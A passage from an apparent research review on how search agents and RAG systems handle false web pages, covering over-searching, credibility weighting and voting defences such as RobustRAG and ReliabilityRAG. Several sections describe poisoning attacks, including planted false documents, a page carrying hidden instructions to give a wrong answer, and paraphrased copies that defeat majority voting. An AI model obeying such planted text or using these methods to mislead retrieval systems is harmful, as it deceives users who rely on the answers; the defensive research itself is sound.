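In Shah and Ozgur's invented worlds, GPT-5 made 6.45 tool calls (searches and page reads) per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. Calls rose by only 2.5%, but accuracy fell by more than two-thirds, so the number of calls per correct answer rose from about 10 to 36. An agent's search log can therefore look almost normal even when the agent makes more than three times as many calls per correct answer.

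The agents had no reason to limit their searches, since searching carried no penalty and their instructions said they could use the tools as often as they liked. Even so, GPT-5 made five or more tool calls on only 62% of the questions with the false article, and OpenAI's o3 on 42%. Many failures came after one or two calls. But GPT-5 once made 162 calls to put regulatory events in order and still got the order wrong.

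Information foraging theory can account for both patterns, because its rule for when to leave works only if the forager can tell what it has gained. An agent can see that an irrelevant page gave it nothing, but it can't tell the same of a convincing false one. The two experiments used different models, but GPT-5-nano at medium effort showed the same contrast by itself in DeepStress.

The size of the response fits the theory less well. If half of the documents are worthless, an agent needs about twice as many searches to learn the same amount. Only two of the three features in DeepStress, relevance and accuracy, determine how much an agent can learn, so agents that made up the whole loss would have spent roughly two-thirds more on average in the halfway scenarios. The agents actually spent 22% more and got fewer answers right. This comparison is rough because the models answered some questions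 from memory and because writing an answer uses tokens regardless of the number of searches.

DeepStress also doesn't test how far agents read down a list before making a new search, which is the decision the theory mainly describes. Each search returned one short document, so an agent could only search again or stop, and it couldn't compare several results at once as it would on the real web.

Some agents also went on searching long after they should have given up. Suppose an agent is initially 90% sure that the search system holds a useful page, and that each search would find such a page 30% of the time. After *n* failed searches, Bayes' rule puts the chance that a useful page exists at

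$$P_n = \frac{0.9 \times 0.7^n}{0.9 \times 0.7^n + 0.1}$$

This chance is 60% after five failures, 20% after ten and less than 1% after twenty. These numbers are invented, but with most reasonable choices the chance is negligible long before 100 searches. GPT-5-mini at high effort made 100 searches in 70% of its runs with irrelevant documents. Its instructions were to search for information to answer the question, and they did not mention cost.

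### Searching more than necessary

Agents also search too much when nothing is wrong with the pages. Xie and colleagues define over-searching as continuing to search after searching has stopped improving the response. They tested for it with 1,188 questions, half of which have no answer. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, some assume something false, such as how many eggs tigers lay, and others leave out necessary details. An agent should decline to answer these or ask for more information.

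Access to search raised nine models' average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. Six of the models were then given different collections to search.

| What the model searched | Answered correctly | Declined correctly | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
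| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| The live web | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |
| Common Crawl pages, without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |

The models used 3.6 times as many tokens per correct response with the Common Crawl pages as with current Wikipedia, and they were right about as often. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to extra searches, but the formula also counts the text a model reads, so longer pages may account for part of it. The pages could not lower accuracy much, because the models could answer about 60% of the answerable questions without searching. This experiment was the closest of the three to everyday browsing, because it used ordinary web pages of mixed quality rather than deliberately false ones.

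Extra searches soon stopped helping. Raising the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to three increased its overall accuracy from 57.4% to 60.9%. With a limit of 19, accuracy was 60.1%, at about twice the cost per correct response. Costs in this test were several times higher than for the same model in the main experiment, so only the trend is safe to use.

The team also stopped the models' successful searches early to find out how many searches they had needed. On average, the models made 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is 70.5% too many, or about one unnecessary search for every four questions. Deep research agents search far more, so they can waste more. The deep research version of o4-mini used 38,900 tokens per correct response, 221 times as many as GPT-4o-mini used without search.

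Models need some sign that a question has no answer before they stop looking. When all the relevant evidence in the results suggested that an unanswerable question had no answer, the models declined to answer 89% to 99% of the time, but they declined only 16% to 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support an answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents they found for unanswerable questions suggested that there was no answer. Content farms may well lower that share, because they have little reason to publish pages saying that nobody knows.

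Telling models that declining was an acceptable response reduced tokens per correct response from 733 to 555. The models declined 60% of unanswerable questions, up from 50%, but their accuracy on answerable ones fell by 1.5 points.

### Training agents to search better

Developers can also train an agent to search efficiently. The usual method rewards a model only when its final answer is right, which gives it little guidance about any particular search. InForage, the agent in *Scent of Knowledge*, earns a reward for the pages it finds as well:

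$$R = \beta^{\max(0,\,T-2)}\,(S + \alpha\,C)$$

*S* is the score of the final answer, *C* is the largest share of the necessary pages that the agent found, and *T* is the number of steps. One search followed by an answer takes two steps and has no penalty, and each further step multiplies the reward by β. With invented settings of α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, an agent that finds every page and answers correctly in two steps gets a reward of 1.5. If it takes five steps, it gets 1.09 for a correct answer and 0.36 for a wrong one.

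To calculate *C*, the developers need to know in advance which pages are the right ones. They had people record 500 search trails and GPT-4o extend these to 20,000, using about 80,000 web pages from early 2025 that had passed a quality filter. InForage, built on a model with 3 billion parameters, answered an average of 41.0% of questions correctly over eight test sets, against 35.6% for the better version of Search-R1. On the developers' own web questions, the scores were 44.1% and 29.2%. Removing the penalty for extra steps lowered accuracy on every test set except the developers' own. A fixed penalty per step may therefore be too strict for questions that need long searches.

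The controller in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, which stops an agent in training once its results are no longer useful, scores each search as follows:

$$U = 0.5 \times \text{novelty} + 0.5 \times \text{effectiveness}$$

Novelty is high when the new passages differ in meaning from those the agent has already retrieved. Effectiveness measures how much the new text raises the probability that the model gives the known right answer. Searching stops when the score is below 0.2 for two searches in a row. If the agent tries to stop after two searches that both scored at least 0.3, but its confidence in the right answer is still low, the controller makes it search once more. The controller intervenes less as training goes on, and the finished agent works without it.

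When both started from the same 3-billion-parameter model, this agent answered 41.1% of questions correctly on average over seven test sets, compared with 32.5% for Search-R1. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the published gain is 9.4 points over the weaker of two versions of Search-R1. The gain over the stronger version is about five points.

The researchers then checked whether the finished agent stopped at the right time, by forcing it to search once more or by taking away its last search.

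| Test set | Agent's own stopping point | One more search | Last search removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real Google queries) | 53.3% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

Adding or removing a search lowered accuracy, and removing one did far more harm. The agent also searched less than an uncontrolled one on the simpler Natural Questions (1.6 searches versus 2.0) and more on HotpotQA (2.4 versus 1.8). An agent can therefore learn to stop at close to the right time when its sources are reliable.

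The main experiments on these two agents did not use polluted results. The stopping tests used a copy of Wikipedia from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and InForage trained on pages that its developers had filtered for quality. Some features of the controller could work badly on a web with convincing false pages. A false claim that appears nowhere else would probably score well on novelty, and the effectiveness score would penalise it only in training, when the right answer is available.

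The researchers also tried a version that does without the right answer. It measures how far a page changes the model's mind and how much it reduces the model's uncertainty:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{after}} \parallel P_{\text{before}}) + \beta \max(0,\, H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}})$$

The first term grows with how much reading the page changes the model's probabilities for each answer, and *H* is the spread of those probabilities. This version averaged 37.3%, still ahead of Search-R1 on the clean test sets. But a page that persuades the model of a false answer would score highly on both terms, because it changes the probabilities and makes the model more certain.

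DeepStress partly tests how trained agents handle bad pages. It compares Search-R1, which was built from the general-purpose model Qwen2.5 and rewarded in training only for correct final answers, with an ordinary version of Qwen2.5 of the same size. With good documents, Search-R1 answered 80% of questions correctly and the ordinary model 63%. In the worst conditions, Search-R1 was still right slightly more often, 35% against 29%, but its reliability-aware score was lower, 0.37 against 0.42. It had become better at finding answers but had almost stopped declining to answer.

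Model size matters too. The largest Qwen2.5 the team tested, with 32 billion parameters and no search training, scored 0.66 in the worst conditions. Every open search agent in DeepStress had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the GPT-5 models are small versions from a generation more than a year old. Larger agents trained in the same way might decline to answer more often.

Rousseau and colleagues suggest training agents in the simulator, because it records which documents were bad and could reward an agent for not relying on them. The training would need a mix of good and bad documents, because an agent that saw only bad ones could get the maximum reward by never answering.

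## Does it help to trust some publishers more than others?

An agent that cannot tell from the text whether a page is false can still consider who published it. A source prior is a weight that a system gives to a publisher, or to a type of publisher, before it reads the page. These weights help a good deal when the system knows which sources are poor, but more than a third of the benefit disappears when a model has to estimate this. Source priors also put good but little-known sites at a disadvantage.

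### Multiplying similarity by a source weight

In the simplest version, the ranker multiplies a page's similarity to the query, *sim*, by the weight λ of its source type *s*:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s_d)$$

Suppose someone asks whether drinking water with meals harms digestion. A lifestyle blog says that it does, in nearly the same words as the question, and has a similarity to the question of 0.82. A drier government health page has a similarity of 0.70, so the blog ranks first on similarity alone. If similarity is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 for blogs and 0.9 for government sites, the government page ranks first, with a score of 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 against the blog's 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41.

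The blog would need a similarity 1.8 times as high, or 1.26, to overtake the government page, but similarity cannot exceed 1. Weights this far apart therefore work almost like a filter.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested this formula on 120 health documents and ten questions, using weights set by hand.

| Source type | Weight |
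|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed article | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User post | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

For each question, the system fetched the 15 most similar documents, applied the weights and kept the best five. The average number of relevant documents among those five rose from 2.4 to 3.6 (precision rose from 0.48 to 0.72). A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, so these figures do not measure accuracy.

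The collection included ten documents with false medical claims, written to resemble the questions. Their share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places across all ten questions. The weights reduced the number of false documents for four questions, made no difference for four and increased it for two. The number can rise because the weights also push down accurate documents from low-rated sources, which may let a false one move up.

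Even this small gain depended on every false document carrying the label "user-generated" or "AI-generated" in its metadata, the stored information about a document. The system could therefore identify poor sources without judging them. When the false documents had more reputable labels, the weights were less effective at keeping them out. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used only ten questions and call their results exploratory.

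### Asking a model to rate the publisher

Web pages carry no reliable label of their publisher's standing, but a language model can guess it from the address. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested this with 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs. Each question came with ten pages from Bing, chosen to mix well-linked and obscure sites. A model scored the ten publishers from their addresses alone, then answered from the highest-scoring pages. For comparison, it also chose pages by relevance to the question and by usefulness for answering it.

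| How the model chose its pages | Correct with one page | Correct with three pages | Correct with five pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 48.7% | 50.3% | 50.7% |
| Usefulness | 55.5% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Publisher's authority | 68.2% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

The figures are averages over five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Given all ten pages, the models were right 55.0% of the time, not much better than tossing a coin. Choosing pages by authority raised every model's accuracy, although with only 120 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Choosing by relevance lowered the average, probably because misleading pages can match a question very well. The test somewhat favours authority because Yao and colleagues picked subjects that obscure sites often get wrong.

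The models were much better at judging large differences in authority between publishers than small ones. Yao and colleagues measured authority with PageRank, the link-based score described earlier. When two sites had very different scores, the largest model picked the higher one from the address alone 99% of the time. When the scores were nearly equal, it did so only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, perhaps because it often rated both sites the same. Adding text from the pages raised that figure to 75%.

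### Training a model to use credibility labels

Giving a model credibility ratings does not ensure that it uses them. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote "high", "medium" or "low" credibility in front of each document in a model's input. One test had 480 four-option news quiz questions, with three fake articles for every real one. With the labels, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 23%, about the same as guessing, to 41%, but the accuracy of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 43% to 28%.

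They then trained models to use the labels, with about 15,000 examples taken mostly from existing question-answering tests. They labelled each document or sentence by how well it matched the question. GPT-3.5 received the labelled documents and the right answer, and wrote an explanation that referred to the labels. The models learned to write such explanations themselves. The trained Mistral 7B answered 61% of the news questions correctly, compared with 32% for the ordinary version given the same labels.

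At test time, a document's label could also depend on its age and source:

$$\text{credibility} = \min(\text{relevance after a penalty for age},\ \text{source reliability})$$

A relevant, recent article from an unreliable source is therefore rated low. The models had seen only relevance labels in training, but they also used labels based on age and source. Keeping the low-rated documents and labelling them worked better than throwing them away, because some contained useful information.

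Pan and colleagues knew which articles were fake, so the source ratings in the news test were always right. This gave them a great advantage over a live system.

Models also prefer some sources to others without being deliberately taught to. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations. When only the named source differed, most models preferred governments to newspapers, and preferred both to private individuals and social media users. But showing the models a social media user's claim twice reversed the preference for the government source.

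Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to resist this. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher $f_t$, sees the conflicting claims once each (*U*). The model in training, the student $f_s$, sees them once each and also with one claim repeated (*R*), and in both cases it has to match the teacher's answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_t(U) \parallel f_s(U)\big) + 0.8\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_t(U) \parallel f_s(R)\big)$$

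$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. With this training and an instruction to consider credibility, the effect of repeating an unattributed claim against a government source fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. When nothing was repeated, the model's preference for the government source also shrank, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The test used multiple-choice questions about facts in tables, a far simpler task than searching the web.

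### ReliableRAG and the cost of not knowing

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual facts instead of publishers and requires no training. One of its test questions asks which cartoon character, created in 1934, the University of Oregon could use under a handshake deal between Leo Harris and Walt Disney. The answer is Donald Duck, but the experimenters added a false document in which the deal was about Mickey Mouse.

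A model first breaks every document into triples, which are short facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". Another model rates each triple's credibility from 0 to 10. It checks from its own knowledge whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them holds. The system then combines the triple's similarity to the query, Φ, with its credibility, η:

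$$R = \alpha\,\Phi + (1-\alpha)\,\eta, \qquad \alpha = 0.4$$

For example, if similarity and credibility both range from 0 to 1, a false triple with similarity 0.9 and credibility 0.1 scores 0.42. A true triple with similarity 0.7 and credibility 0.9 scores 0.82.

The system then links triples into a chain of reasoning. A model reads the question and the highest-scoring triples, and either picks one to add or decides that the chain already contains enough to answer. In the example, it picks the triple about Harris's deal with Disney. The system adds that triple to the question and scores all the triples again, which brings Donald Duck's creation date to the top. The system keeps several chains at once. Each chain's confidence is the product of the probabilities of the model's choices, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 give a confidence of 0.56. The five most confident chains supply the material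 for the final answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions from each of three sets that require combining facts. Each question came with 10 or 20 Wikipedia passages and one false document supporting a wrong answer. In one condition, they gave the system credibility scores of 10 for every Wikipedia passage and 1 for the false document. In the other, a small language model, GLM-4-Flash, estimated the scores. The table shows exact-match accuracy when Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote the answers from the triples.

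| Test set | Ordinary RAG, no false document | Ordinary RAG, one false document | ReliableRAG, credibility given | ReliableRAG, credibility estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.9% | 19.3% | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.5% | 12.5% | 45.4% | 29.9% |
| MuSiQue | 18.9% | 3.3% | 29.1% | 19.5% |

The condition with given scores shows roughly what a perfect list of trustworthy publishers could achieve. Estimating credibility instead lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points, which is 37% to 47% of the improvement over ordinary RAG with the false document. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, much of the improvement must come from the triples and chains themselves, since ReliableRAG with given scores was nearly twice as accurate as ordinary RAG on clean documents.

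A much simpler method, writing each document's credibility score into the model's input, came close to ReliableRAG on HotpotQA. It scored 48.4% with given scores and 38.5% with estimated ones. With estimated scores, ReliableRAG led by only 1.8 points on HotpotQA, but by 6.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.2 on MuSiQue.

The estimates were moderately good for documents and poor for triples. Given a random Wikipedia passage and a random false document, GLM-4-Flash gave the passage the better score about 86% of the time. For triples the figure was 67%, and guessing would give 50%. Some of the shortfall arises because a false document also contains true facts. In a simplified version of the system without chains, replacing GLM-4-Flash with a better estimator, the larger Qwen3.5-35B, raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 34.4% to 41.3%.

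The estimator relies on its own knowledge, so it would probably do worse on recent or obscure subjects. A publisher's reputation is more useful there because it doesn't depend on the model's knowledge.

### Can a deceiver borrow a good name?

A system that trusts certain names gives deceivers a reason to imitate those names. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested how much a site's identity affects an agent's choices. They took pairs of products, hotels or papers that met the same requirements, one from a site the agent favoured and one from a site it avoided, and swapped the names and addresses without changing the text. All 12 models chose an item more often when it carried the favoured site's name and address, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points. The effect was largest in shopping for 11 of the 12.

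Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found the same with news. Models chose one of three articles about each of 3,855 events, and swapping the outlets' names changed their choices. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. The preference also depended on how the outlet's name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given its full name, but in 53% when given the handle "@apfactcheck". Models could therefore trust a look-alike name more than the real outlet's own account, and Khan and colleagues warn of impersonation.

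Exact checking would partly solve this problem. A program can compare a page's registered domain with a list, and a look-alike address would not match. This would cover the most important cue, because Song and colleagues found that the address alone accounted for over 80% of the effect of showing the source in nine of eleven models. It would not stop someone who takes over a respected site or gets a false article published there. Nor would it help with pages that merely look authoritative, such as the imitation scientific papers that misled research agents in the tests described earlier.

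### What happens to good small sites?

Source priors can also make an agent choose the worse page. Song and colleagues compared items that differed by one requirement, such as two hotels of which only one had parking, and counted the cases in which the agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, agents chose the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and subjects). They did so 2% of the time with the sites reversed and 19% with two neutral sites. Song and colleagues used the same agent runs to sort sites into favoured and avoided, which probably exaggerates the contrast, a problem the label-swapping test does not have.

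One likely cause is that a model learns to use the site as a shortcut for quality. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose between products from invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time when the products were equally good. When each shop had the better product in half of the pairs, the models chose evenly. The models also initially chose Amazon over its rivals 54–63% of the time, and balanced training reduced this to 50–52%.

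When a listing gave no price, agents sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings reduced their preference for that shop by 3 to 28 points in five models. An agent that opens a page to find the missing fact might therefore treat small sites more fairly than one that chooses from snippets.

Some tests for research agents also favor established publishers. *SourceBench* (2026) gives the top mark for domain authority to government and university sites, major news outlets and brands more than ten years old. An unknown blog or small business gets three out of five. *DREAM* (2026) lowers an agent's mark for citing an unverified blog, even when the blog supports the claim. Developers who tune agents to do well on such tests will steer them away from new sites, whatever those sites contain.

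Weighting publishers by subject would help specialists, and models already do this to some extent. In Khan and colleagues' tests, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for medical papers but only 19% for papers on computer vision. Yet a small site needs some reputation before a model can associate it with a subject. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in PageRank, which is slow to recognize new authorities and can rank a respected specialist blog below a general news site.

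Learning weights from experience may not solve the problem either, because a source that starts with a low weight may never rank high enough for its weight to increase. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon adjusted their weights after each question, depending on which documents reached the top five. Blogs, user posts and unknown sources never reached the top five in that run, so their weights never changed.

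### Machine-written pages on respected sites

Giving a whole domain one trust weight treats all its pages alike, including the machine-written pages that respected sites also carry. This is less of a problem when the publisher is careful, because it may well have checked those pages. It is a greater problem on forums and blogging platforms, where one domain carries the work of thousands of unrelated authors.

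Scoring individual facts, as ReliableRAG does, addresses this because a false claim can get a low score on any site. But such scores are still unreliable, as the 67% figure shows. Giving machine-written pages a low weight is a poor alternative. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon rate "AI-generated" below "unknown", but in the NAVER experiment with content-farm articles, this would have pushed down the more accurate pages.

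### Sites with no track record

Lists of trusted or distrusted publishers usually leave out the rarely cited sites that supply most of chatbots' machine-written sources. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) combined two open lists of problem sites into one covering 2,672 domains. He and Govindan classified about 8,500 sites as mostly machine-written in their sample alone, though many of those may be harmless. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models judge news outlets, describes the widely used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check as contested and centred on English-language media.

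A system has to give unlisted sites some default weight, and that choice can decide the ranking. With the weights from the health test, a specialist's unlisted site with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.28, while a news article with a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.30 and ranks higher.

The most promising response is to predict a site's credibility from other evidence. *CrediBench* (2025) uses monthly copies of the web to record the links between sites, their content and how both change over time. Models that used all three kinds of evidence sorted sites into reliable and unreliable with 85% accuracy, compared with 56% for earlier methods. However, the 662,000 labelled sites include malware and phishing sites, which are probably easier to recognise than a fluently written site with wrong facts.

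Accuracy of 85% is also too low for banning sites outright. Suppose that one site in ten is unreliable and that the prediction is right 85% of the time for both kinds. Of every 1,000 sites, it would flag 85 unreliable ones and 135 reliable ones, so about 60% of the flagged sites would be reliable. It is safer to use a predicted score as a mild weight that a very relevant page can still overcome.

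## Does it help to look for agreement among sources?

An agent that knows nothing about a site can still check whether other sites give the same answer. Agreement is strong evidence if the sites reached the answer separately, but it adds nothing if they copied one another. Voting methods based on agreement can withstand one or two planted pages among ten. But they count pages, and a language model can turn one false claim into many differently worded pages at almost no cost.

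### Why agreement is evidence

Suppose that two independent sources are each right 40% of the time and otherwise pick one of ten wrong answers at random. Both give the right answer 16% of the time and the same wrong answer 3.6% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 82% of the time, about twice as often as either source alone. If the second source copied the first, they would always agree and still be right only 40% of the time.

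Voting on a yes-or-no claim works in a similar way. If five independent pages are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

If a page is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among five copies of it is also right 70% of the time. Voting also lowers accuracy when each source is usually wrong. If five independent pages were each right 40% of the time, the majority would be right only 32% of the time.

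An agent should also give more weight to better sources. A source with accuracy *a* confirms a true claim with probability *a* and a false one with probability 1 − *a*, so its support multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by *a*/(1 − *a*). Independent sources multiply the odds in turn, which means that their logarithms add:

$$\text{weight of a source} = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and one that is right half the time has a weight of zero. The 90% source therefore outweighs five independent 60% sources (2.03 in total) but not six (2.43).

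Most real sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. The usual discount for dependence treats *n* pages whose errors have a correlation of *c* as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,c}$$

independent pages. With *c* = 0.5, ten pages count as about 1.8, and no number of pages can count as more than 2. If each page is right 60% of the time, even a thousand of them weigh less (0.81) than a single source that is right 70% of the time (0.85). The formula comes from the statistics of averages, so it is only a rough guide for votes. An agent also has no direct way to measure *c*. Most voting defences leave it out and assume instead that only a few of the pages are bad.

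### Answering from each page separately

RobustRAG was the first defence of this kind with a formal guarantee. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a question from each of ten passages separately and then combined the answers, so that a planted passage could corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

Combining free-text answers is harder than counting votes, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" give the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear in at least a fifth of the answers. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords alone. If there are ten answers and one planted passage names Mount Fuji, "Fuji" appears in only one answer, so the method drops it.

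The guarantee is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions. Suppose there are six votes from honest passages for one option and three for the next. One planted passage can add only one vote to the runner-up, so it cannot change the result, whatever its text. Xiang and colleagues call such a question certified. With one planted passage among ten, they certified correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news and 38% of similar questions without options.

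The certified figure is the minimum accuracy under any possible attack. RobustRAG did much better than that under the attacks the team ran. On questions without answer options, a passage with a false answer cut ordinary RAG's accuracy from 69% to 16%, while RobustRAG's stayed at 72%. The team used only 100 questions per test set, and RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

The guarantee holds only if the useful honest passages outnumber the planted ones, so it disappears when five of the ten are bad, as in DeepStress's halfway scenarios. RobustRAG also does not suit questions that require combining facts from several pages. A page about the 1996 draft and a page about MVP awards might each fail to answer the basketball question on its own. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

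*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana et al., 2025) improves on the keyword step, which loses a lot of information. The system also answers from each page separately, but a second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers do not contradict one another and writes the final answer from their full text. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked pages, assuming that deceivers find it harder to reach the top of the results.

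The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions about recent news when one of the ten pages it read contained hidden instructions to give a wrong answer.

| Method | No attack | Planted page ranked first | Planted page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages read together | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The gain was larger for longer answers. When the model wrote short biographies and nobody attacked, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100, about the same as reading all the pages together (81), while RobustRAG scored 61. Shen and colleagues prove that their system is very likely to exclude every planted page if at most a fifth of the pages are planted, there are many pages and the contradiction checker rarely errs. With a perfect checker, the limit rises to just under half.

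A more recent method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), compares the embeddings of many small subsets of the retrieved texts and selects the centre of the tightest group that contains more than half of the subsets. Like the other two methods, it depends on most of the sources being honest. If most of the pages on a list repeat the same lie, all three methods will tend to select it.

### Learning which sources to trust

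Agreement can also reveal which sources are reliable, without the hand-set weights or publisher ratings that source priors need. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a system called RA-RAG that first puts a set of factual questions to every source. It starts by giving all sources equal weight and takes the most popular answer to each question as correct. It then scores each source by how often it matched those answers, leaving out questions the source could not answer, and turns the score *w* into a new weight:

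$$v = N w - 1$$

Here *N* is the number of sources. RA-RAG then repeats the vote with the new weights until the weights settle. With nine sources, one that matched 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1 and one that matched 60% gets 4.4, so two of the weaker sources outvote the better one. With weights suited to a yes-or-no claim, it would take six. RA-RAG's flatter weights suit questions with many possible answers, where independent sources seldom make the same mistake.

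Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on simulated sources. In the hardest test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. A vote that counted all sources equally became much less accurate once more than four were bad, while RA-RAG's accuracy held up well. But RA-RAG can stay accurate with a bad majority only if the bad sources make different mistakes. If five of the nine gave identical false answers, those answers would win the first vote, and RA-RAG would rate the five as reliable in every later round.

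RA-RAG does not need to consult every source for each question. In a test with 1,000 simulated sources, consulting only the four most reliable sources with relevant information gave 77% accuracy and used about 5,400 tokens per question. Consulting all 1,000 gave 78% and used 627,000 tokens.

The researchers also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News.

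| Source | Claims checked | Estimated share true | Actual share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| A breaking-news account on X | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are close, but these were favourable cases. The politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, so many already had published checks. Hwang and colleagues say the method is hard to apply to specialised subjects, where few sources cover the same claims. It would therefore do little for small specialist sites, which fixed source weights already put at a disadvantage. The estimates also need regular updates, because someone could take over a source with a good record.

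### When the sources that agree are copies

Publishers were copying one another long before language models. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the 200,000 articles were only about 28% of the collection and many of the originals were left out. In a labelled sample of 150 matches, most came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or licensed content, but 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login notices.

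The same team tested whether language models treat copies as separate confirmations. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and asked four models whether each claim was true. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of them. The table shows the share they accepted after reading reports from invented news outlets.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three identical copies, with a note that they share one source |
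|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models were swayed mostly by the number of reports and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished copies from differently worded reports, but this made rewording more effective, since it accepted every claim that appeared in three wordings. It also overreacted to the note. Three copies of one report should count as one source, but the model accepted none of the copied claims with the note, compared with 64% of claims from a single report. It also rejected true claims with the note, so a note applied by mistake could make it ignore real news.

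Commercial search assistants make a similar mistake. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers from Tencent's assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed the service's own correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several web addresses that traced back to the same original evidence, so counting citations would overstate the support for those answers.

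Asking several agents to vote does not solve the problem if they read the same pages. In an experiment reported in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed of material accepted a rumour more than half of the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

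Machine-written pages make this harder because they rarely repeat a source word for word, so pages derived from one another can look like independent support, as the NAVER articles could. A model that finds a page it wrote itself may also treat its own earlier answer as outside confirmation.

### How copies keep the original out of view

Copies of a false answer can mislead a searching agent without winning a vote among sources. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested agents on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agents could search a collection of 21 million passages up to four times, with three results per search. The researchers added one to eight paraphrased copies of a false answer and left the passage with the true answer in place.

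A single copy changed 29% to 48% of the answers that agents had previously got right, and eight copies changed 58% to 73%. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 switched answers about as often as the 7-billion-parameter version.

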